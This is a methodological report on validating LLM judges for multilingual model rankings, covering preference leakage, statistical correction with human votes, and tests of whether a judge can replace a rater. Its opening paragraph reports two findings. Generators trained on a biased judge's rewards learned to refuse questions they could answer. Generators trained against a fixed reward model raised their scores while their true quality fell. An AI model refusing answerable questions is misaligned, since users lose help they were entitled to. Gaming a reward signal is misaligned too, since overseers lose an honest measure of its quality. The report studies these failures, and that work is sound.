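*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when a judge's errors followed a pattern, they carried over into a generator trained on its rewards. If the judge undervalued a certain kind of correct answer, the generator learned to refuse such questions even when it could answer them correctly. Using a jury of judges did not remove the biases that its members shared. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that when a generator keeps training against a fixed reward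 model, its true quality eventually falls while its score keeps rising.

Testing a student with its own teacher as the judge would hide this. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favor students trained on their own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. All three teachers judged the students against each other on two English benchmarks. For each pair of students, the leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both students' teachers.

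For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, each would win about 62% of contests when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher judged. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. This doesn't show that either judge is unbiased, since the measure can't detect a preference that both judges share.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge and the student were related, using the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini.

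| How the judge influenced the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Student trained on the judge's answers | 23.6% |
| Student trained on answers from a model that had learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Student trained on answers from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Student trained by DPO on the judge's verdicts | 5.2% |
| Student trained on answers from a distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |

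Training on verdicts caused far less leakage than training on answers, which is reassuring for reward models. But leakage through an intermediate model was barely weaker, so a judge several steps removed from the training data may still be biased. Few developers publish enough about their data for outsiders to trace such links.

The bias seems to work through style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% (with a newer Gemini as judge). Telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set cut the gap between GPT-4's mistakes in favour of its students and its mistakes against them from 17.8 points to 7.3.

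A simpler check is to add a second judge from an unrelated model family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental coach, compares how strongly each judge and an unrelated control judge prefer the student from the first judge's family. It flags a bias only if the first judge favors that student more than the control does, by a margin too large to be chance. In a low-resource language, however, the control judge may misread the answers in the same way as the teacher, and only people who speak the language can detect this.

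## How many human votes are still needed?

Most multilingual studies compare their judge with people in at least one language, but often not in the languages where the judge is weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examined 33 such studies. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human judgements or an answer key in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight, including MIRAGE-Bench, did not test it. Ten of the 33 relied on GPT models alone.

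### Why an English check doesn't carry over

According to the survey's table, only 15 of the 33 studies tested the judge in every language they used it for. Three tested some of the languages, two tested only English, and three gave a pooled figure without naming the languages it covered. Mendonça and colleagues (2024), for example, trained a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where such ratings already existed.

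Of the eight studies with no check, three used their judges in low-resource languages. MIRAGE-Bench used them in Yoruba, Swahili and four others. Duwal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score Nepali text and justified this with earlier work on how many languages such models handle. Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score answers in Yoruba.

Based on the exam test by Liu and colleagues, a team that tried the judge Jev on 200 answers would expect about 187 correct verdicts in English but about 150 in Yoruba. A test in English alone would not show this drop, or whether the judge had begun to accept wrong answers or to reject right ones in Yoruba.

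Checking a model judge against people on one question doesn't show how well it will agree with them on another. When Sitaram and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to assess summaries, its agreement with people (kappa) was 0.42 on gender assumptions in the summaries and 0.03 on their quality.

### Correcting verdicts with a few votes

A small set of votes can also correct a judge's results, through a method called *prediction-powered inference*. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain how it works for model judges. People vote on a random sample of the pairs, and the judge gives verdicts on those pairs and on many others. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0,

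corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the other pairs + average of (vote − verdict) on the shared pairs

Suppose the judge gives generator A a win rate of 0.58 on 5,000 pairs that have no human votes. On another 200 pairs, rated by both people and the judge, A's win rate is 0.50 according to people and 0.56 according to the judge. The judge overrates A by 0.06 on these pairs, so the corrected rate is 0.58 − 0.06 = 0.52.

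The correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause, but the size of the bias is itself an estimate from 200 pairs. With N pairs that have only verdicts and n shared pairs, the variance of the corrected rate is

(variance of the verdicts) / N + (variance of vote − verdict) / n

The first term is tiny when N is 5,000. The second depends on how often the judge and the voters disagree. If they agree on 70% of the shared pairs, adding the judge's 5,000 verdicts to the 200 votes widens the 95% margin around 0.52 from 6.9 to 7.7 percentage points.

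A weighted version avoids this by averaging the corrected rate with the plain human rate, giving the corrected rate more weight the more strongly votes and verdicts correlate. With the best weight, the margin is never wider than with votes alone, apart from the error in estimating the weight. The table continues the example with two levels of agreement.

| | 70% agreement | 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
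| Margin, 200 votes alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Margin, plain correction | ±7.7 points | ±5.5 points |
| Margin, weighted correction | ±6.4 points | ±5.0 points |
| Votes that would give the weighted margin | 237 | 383 |

So at 70% agreement, 5,000 verdicts are worth about 37 extra votes.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents an alternative that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest case, this reverses the earlier calculation for a judge that misses 10% of A's wins and credits A with 30% of B's wins. If that judge scores A as winning 54% of contests, A's true win rate is (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 40%. Estimating the two error rates usually still requires human votes.

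With either method, the human votes have to come from the language being evaluated. If the judge overrates A by six points in English and underrates it by four in Yoruba, applying the English correction to the Yoruba result would increase its error.

### The limit on what verdicts can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method has a smaller variance than the weighted correction if every vote and verdict is either a win or a loss and the shared pairs are a random sample. They also showed that even with unlimited verdicts, n votes give at most the precision of n / (1 − ρ²) votes alone, where ρ is the correlation between votes and verdicts. Verdicts can therefore replace at most a share ρ² of the votes.

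When the voters and the judge each split evenly between two generators, ρ equals kappa, which is twice the agreement minus 1. The table shows how many votes would then give the same precision as 200 votes without a judge.

| Agreement between judge and voters | Kappa | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 192 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 168 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 128 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 102 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 72 |

"Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier" shows that a judge's verdicts can save at most half of the human labels when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. More exactly, ρ², the largest share of labels the verdicts can save, can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score.

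For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 exam questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. A judge that approved every answer would be just as accurate but provide no information. A more useful judge might reject five of the ten wrong answers and five of the right ones. It would also grade 90 answers correctly, but its ρ² would be only 0.2, so it would save at most a fifth of the labels.

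In an arena, the model's "score" is its win rate, and the condition often fails. For example, the theorem doesn't cover a generator that wins 55% of its contests when the judge agrees with voters 70% of the time. The general bound of 1 / (1 − ρ²) still applies, and it is usually stricter. To save more than half of the votes in an even match, a judge would have to agree with voters more than 85% of the time. The best judge in Lushtaku and colleagues' English test had a kappa of 0.17, which would save about 3% of the votes. PARIKSHA's kappa of 0.49 would save roughly a quarter, if ties don't change the result much.

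Dorner and colleagues also measured the saving in human votes on MT-Bench, where experts had compared the answers of six generators and GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of the human votes for some generators, but never fully doubled it. In earlier applications that the paper reviews, the gain was rarely more than 50%.

The paper lists several exceptions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could in principle make each label worth four. Tasks that are much easier to check than to do are another. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of plain verdicts also helps a little. On an English exam, this raised the gain slightly above a factor of two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but not for one stronger than the judge.

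Prediction-powered inference saves only 3% of the votes, whereas Han and Kim's two best judges identified the voters' favourite from fewer contests than the voters themselves needed. The results differ because the two approaches make different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference assumes nothing about the judge's bias, so it has to measure that bias again for every generator, which takes nearly as many votes as measuring the win rate directly. Using verdicts on their own requires no votes but assumes that the bias is small. In Han and Kim's test, that assumption was good for two judges and very poor for GPT-6 Luna, and votes were needed to find out which judges it fitted.

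### Borrowing votes from older generators

Chatzi and colleagues (2024) applied prediction-powered inference to whole rankings, giving each generator a set of possible ranks. But every generator needs some human votes, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, point out. Their own method, ANCHOR, places a new generator that has no votes by using past votes on older ones. It assumes that

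log odds that the judge prefers A to B = c × (a − b) + bias

where a and b are the strengths that people's votes imply, c is the judge's sensitivity to differences in strength, and the bias depends on measurable features of the two answers. Votes on the older generators give their strengths. The judge's verdicts on the same generators then give c and the bias, and its verdicts on the new generator give the one remaining unknown, the new generator's strength.

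The researchers tested ANCHOR on 20 generators from Chatbot Arena, using 23,284 human votes and about 188,000 verdicts from ten judges. They treated each generator in turn as new and hid its votes. ANCHOR's typical error in estimating a generator's strength was 0.182, or 32 Elo points. The error was 50 points with JudgeArena's method of estimating Elo ratings, which pools votes and verdicts as if they came from the same voters. On average, ANCHOR's rank for a generator differed from its rank in the human votes by about half a place.

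Its margins of error were less reliable. The 95% intervals should have contained the human score for about 19 of the 20 generators, but did so for 14. Part of the shortfall may come from errors in the human scores, which the intervals don't account for.

Even if the model is right, more verdicts can't remove all the uncertainty. Doubling all the strengths and halving c would leave the verdicts unchanged, so measuring how far apart the generators are requires votes. In a simulation with 1,000 votes, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of verdicts from 1,000 to 16,000. The uncertainty from verdicts shrank a lot, but the uncertainty from votes hardly changed. Extra verdicts do keep helping to determine which of two nearly equal generators is better, because rescaling the strengths doesn't affect a tie.

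ANCHOR would also miss a bias that the measured features don't capture, such as a preference for one company's models. In a new language, c may change. Kargi and Salinas found that judges gave larger score differences in Vietnamese and Korean than in English. A team would therefore need past votes on older generators in the same language, which compar:IA can supply for French but nobody can supply for most low-resource languages.

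Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, make fewer assumptions about how the judge works. They widen the margin for a new case based on how far the judge was off in earlier ones. Suppose the judge gives a new generator a win rate of 58%, with a margin of 1.4 points. On 19 older generators with plenty of votes, the human win rate ranged from nine points below the judge's to three points above it. If the new generator is like a random draw from the same population, its gap falls within that range 90% of the time (18 chances in 20). The interval for its human win rate then runs from 58 − 1.4 − 9 = 47.6% to 58 + 1.4 + 3 = 62.4%. Counting both sources of error, it contains the true rate at least 85% of the time.

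The judge's errors in 19 languages with human votes may not give a reliable margin for a twentieth language without any, because the languages with votes are not a random sample. They tend to be the ones with the most text and the most speakers online, so the judge's errors in French, German and Korean probably understate its errors in Yoruba. Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the cases become less alike, but using their result still requires an estimate of how much the languages differ.

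### Can the judge stand in for one rater?

Before correcting a ranking, a researcher may want to know whether a model judges as well as another speaker of the language would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for this that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three Yoruba speakers vote on the same 100 pairs. A researcher leaves out the first speaker and checks, for each pair, whether the judge or that speaker agrees with more of the other two. Say the judge does better on 20 pairs, the speaker does better on 16, and they tie on the other 64. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as the speaker on 84% of pairs, and the speaker does at least as well as the judge on 80%.

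The researcher then subtracts an allowance from the speaker's figure, because human votes cost more. With an illustrative allowance of 10 points, the judge leads by 84 − 70 = 14 points. The standard error is about 6 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. The researcher repeats the comparison for the second and third speakers and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the speakers, here two of the three.

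Calderon and colleagues tried six models, and on nine of ten data sets at least one of them passed with some form of prompt. Those models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now out of date.

Their test works best when the same few people rate everything, but in a crowd of volunteers, different people rate different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the test to need only three or more votes per item, from anyone. The adapted test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three votes for each, and replaces one with the judge's verdict. It then compares agreement within the all-human and mixed panels, using a statistic related to kappa. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human panel's agreement is 0.40, its disagreement is 0.60, so the mixed panel's agreement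 must stay above 0.34.

In simulations, where the right answer is known, a judge better than the raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. A worse judge passed less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real data sets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, 35% of the combinations of judge and data set passed. With each judge's best prompt, 47% passed, but choosing that prompt after seeing the results overstates the judge's performance.

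On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between text answers, the human panel's agreement was 0.28. Replacing one of the three votes with a verdict from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while using Llama 3.1 8B instead lowered it to 0.12, below the test's minimum of 0.21.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. A judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their data sets of preferences between generated outputs fell below 0.2. Agreement was 0.54 among PARIKSHA's voters and about 0.2 in the arena votes that Lushtaku and colleagues rechecked. Whatever the level of agreement, a team usually has to gather new votes to get three per contest.

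Neither test guarantees a correct ranking. The first section described a judge that had a kappa of 0.8 with people but turned one in six of A's wins into losses. It would probably pass easily and still report a tie between A and B. A judge can also pass by matching the majority while ignoring a smaller group, such as the speakers of one dialect. If each group matters, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each, which takes three votes per item from every group.

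### What 200 votes can show

Say a team collects votes on 200 pairs in one language, and the judge agrees with 70% of them. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.064

or about 6 percentage points, so the judge's true rate of agreement is probably between 64% and 76%. With 50 pairs the margin would be 13 points, with 100 it would be 9, and with 500 it would be 4.

That is enough to show that the judge does much better than a coin toss, but not enough to choose between two good judges. If a second judge agrees with 75% of the votes, and the two judges differ on a fifth of the pairs, the five-point gap between them has a margin of error of about six points.

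Two hundred votes measure bias towards a particular generator even less precisely. In an arena of ten generators, each appears in only 40 of the 200 pairs, so the difference between its win rates with the judge and with people is uncertain by about 17 points. Awuni and colleagues found that judges raised the scores of their own model family by 6.7 points on average. If the judge and the voters agree 70% of the time, a team would need votes on about 520 pairs that include that family's generator to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size.

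The number of human votes needed depends heavily on the question. Checking whether a judge can stand in for a speaker takes about 200 pairs with three votes each. At the pay and speed of PARIKSHA's voters, those 600 votes would take 50 hours and cost about $70. Ranking fifty generators from votes alone, with 500 votes each, takes 12,500 votes, since each vote compares two generators. If the team wants to measure each generator's win rate without assuming the judge's bias is small, a judge with 70% agreement lowers the total to about 10,500.

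### A procedure for one new language

The survey's closing checklist for studies that use model judges includes a check in every language and a margin of error for each, but doesn't give the number of votes to collect. The other sources provide most of the numbers. A team that wants to add, say, Yoruba to an existing arena could sensibly work in the following order.

1. Look for a cheaper measure first. Questions with an answer key don't need a judge, and a language-identification program can catch answers in the wrong language.
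2. Draw about 200 pairs at random from the contests the judge will actually decide, with the same generators and the same kind of prompt. Pairs translated from an English test set are a poor substitute.
3. Get three votes on each pair from people who read the language well. Record how the team chose them, what they were paid, and what they know about the subject and the dialect.
4. Measure how far the voters agree with each other. If agreement is below 0.2, improve the instructions first, as MEMERAG's team did with its flow chart.
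5. Run at least two judges from different model families on the pairs, in both orders. Apply one of the two tests for replacing a rater, and publish each judge's agreement with its margin.
6. If no judge passes, rank the generators by votes alone and accept wider margins. If one passes, use its verdicts for the full ranking, and spend any remaining votes on generators from the judge's own family and on close contests that matter.
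7. Where there are enough votes on a generator, publish the weighted corrected win rate next to the judge's own. A large gap between the two is a reason to collect more votes on that generator.
8. Repeat the check when the judge, the task or the general quality of the generators changes. A judge that could separate fluent Yoruba from gibberish may not be able to separate two fluent answers.
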